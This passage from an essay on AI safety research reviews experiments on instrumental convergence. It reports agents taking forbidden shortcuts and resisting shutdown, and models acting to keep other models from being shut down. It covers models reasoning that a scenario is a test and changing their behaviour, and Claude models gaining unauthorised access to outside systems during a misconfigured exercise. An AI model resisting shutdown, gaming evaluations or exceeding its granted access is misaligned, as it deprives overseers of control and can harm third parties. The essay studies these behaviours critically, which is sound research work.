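We can't rank the three influences from these ranges, because the studies count different behaviours and the size of each range depends on how large a change the researchers made. A gentler obstacle would have had a smaller effect than a blocked route, and different models would have produced a different gap.

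The environment's effect also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in any condition of *Instrumental Choices*, so blocking the route made no visible difference to it. In the follow-up, a reminder to report obstacles reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's shortcuts from 7 in 9 runs to none, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 6 to 4. Repeating every combination of model and environment could separate these effects from chance, as Travisano and colleagues did with bacteria, but three repeats are too few when shortcuts occur in only one run in 20.

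### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if its reasoning treats a scenario as a possible test, and the direction of the change is hard to predict. It might follow the rules more carefully if it concludes that someone will check, or treat an obstacle as part of a puzzle if it concludes that nothing is at stake. Google DeepMind found the second kind of reasoning in its shutdown experiment. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply under the original instructions, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of cases. When the instructions had already told it to allow a shutdown, failures were much rarer, but 89% of them included such doubts.

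Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using realistic work and avoiding fictional characters. They found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 runs, and the agent took no shortcut in 10 of those 11. But this method detects suspicion only when a model puts it into words.

Tools that examine a network's internal activity can sometimes detect the rest. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic used such tools on test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the conversations, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse. Without that estimate, we can't tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's newest models would carry over to real work.

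Models that believe they are in a simulation can also do real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These were security exercises, so the cases are weak evidence about whether the models would break into systems during ordinary work.

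### Behaviour that only looks instrumental

Some behaviour resembles self-preservation or power-seeking but has another cause. In *SysAdmin*, the researchers sometimes sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its task. The alert included a code that the model's original instructions had mentioned. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Claude argued that an impostor had copied the code, and GPT-5.2 asked for better proof of who had sent the alert. Without these explanations, the refusals could be mistaken for resistance to control. The alert reached Claude as an ordinary user message, which made its suspicion more reasonable. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking.

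Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score has a similar problem. The model could see the names of later tasks, and after finishing a task it sometimes started the next one without waiting for instructions, guessing what was required. The judge counted some of this as power-seeking. The researchers think that much of it was hallucination and that measuring hallucination separately would have lowered the score.

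Automatic scoring can also be wrong. In the three cases from *Instrumental Choices* that the review didn't confirm, the agents had followed the official procedure, but a program apparently misclassified harmless file operations as tampering.

In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), models also acted to keep other models from being shut down, and did so more often when they knew those models existed. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the way people protect one another. If so, copying people could also produce apparent self-preservation in tests of a single model. To distinguish such imitation from instrumental self-preservation, researchers need to vary whether survival is useful, as the DeepMind team did by moving the shutdown to the end of the task.

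### Short tasks and borrowed goals

All these experiments are short. A run of *Instrumental Choices* lasted at most half an hour of working time, and a *SysAdmin* task ended after 25 turns. Just as the delivery robot had no use for a charging point on a day with only 15 parcels, an agent that will finish within half an hour has little use for savings, allies or a spare copy of itself. Low rates in these tests therefore don't imply low rates in work that lasts for weeks. Azarm and colleagues chained ten tasks together partly for this reason, but they accept that even ten tasks may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear.

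The experiments also provide little evidence about the wide range of final goals in Bostrom's thesis. The seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* have different objectives, but each also has its own tools, rules and shortcut. Three of the tasks produced 84.9% of the cases, and we can't tell whether their objectives or their surroundings were responsible. In nearly every test, the agent also gets its goal from a user's instructions, so another instruction can easily override it. One reader of the DeepMind post proposed giving a model a goal through training instead, then checking whether it resists shutdown when no instruction conflicts with the shutdown request. Training several copies of one model towards different goals and putting them in the same environment would come closer to testing Bostrom's thesis.
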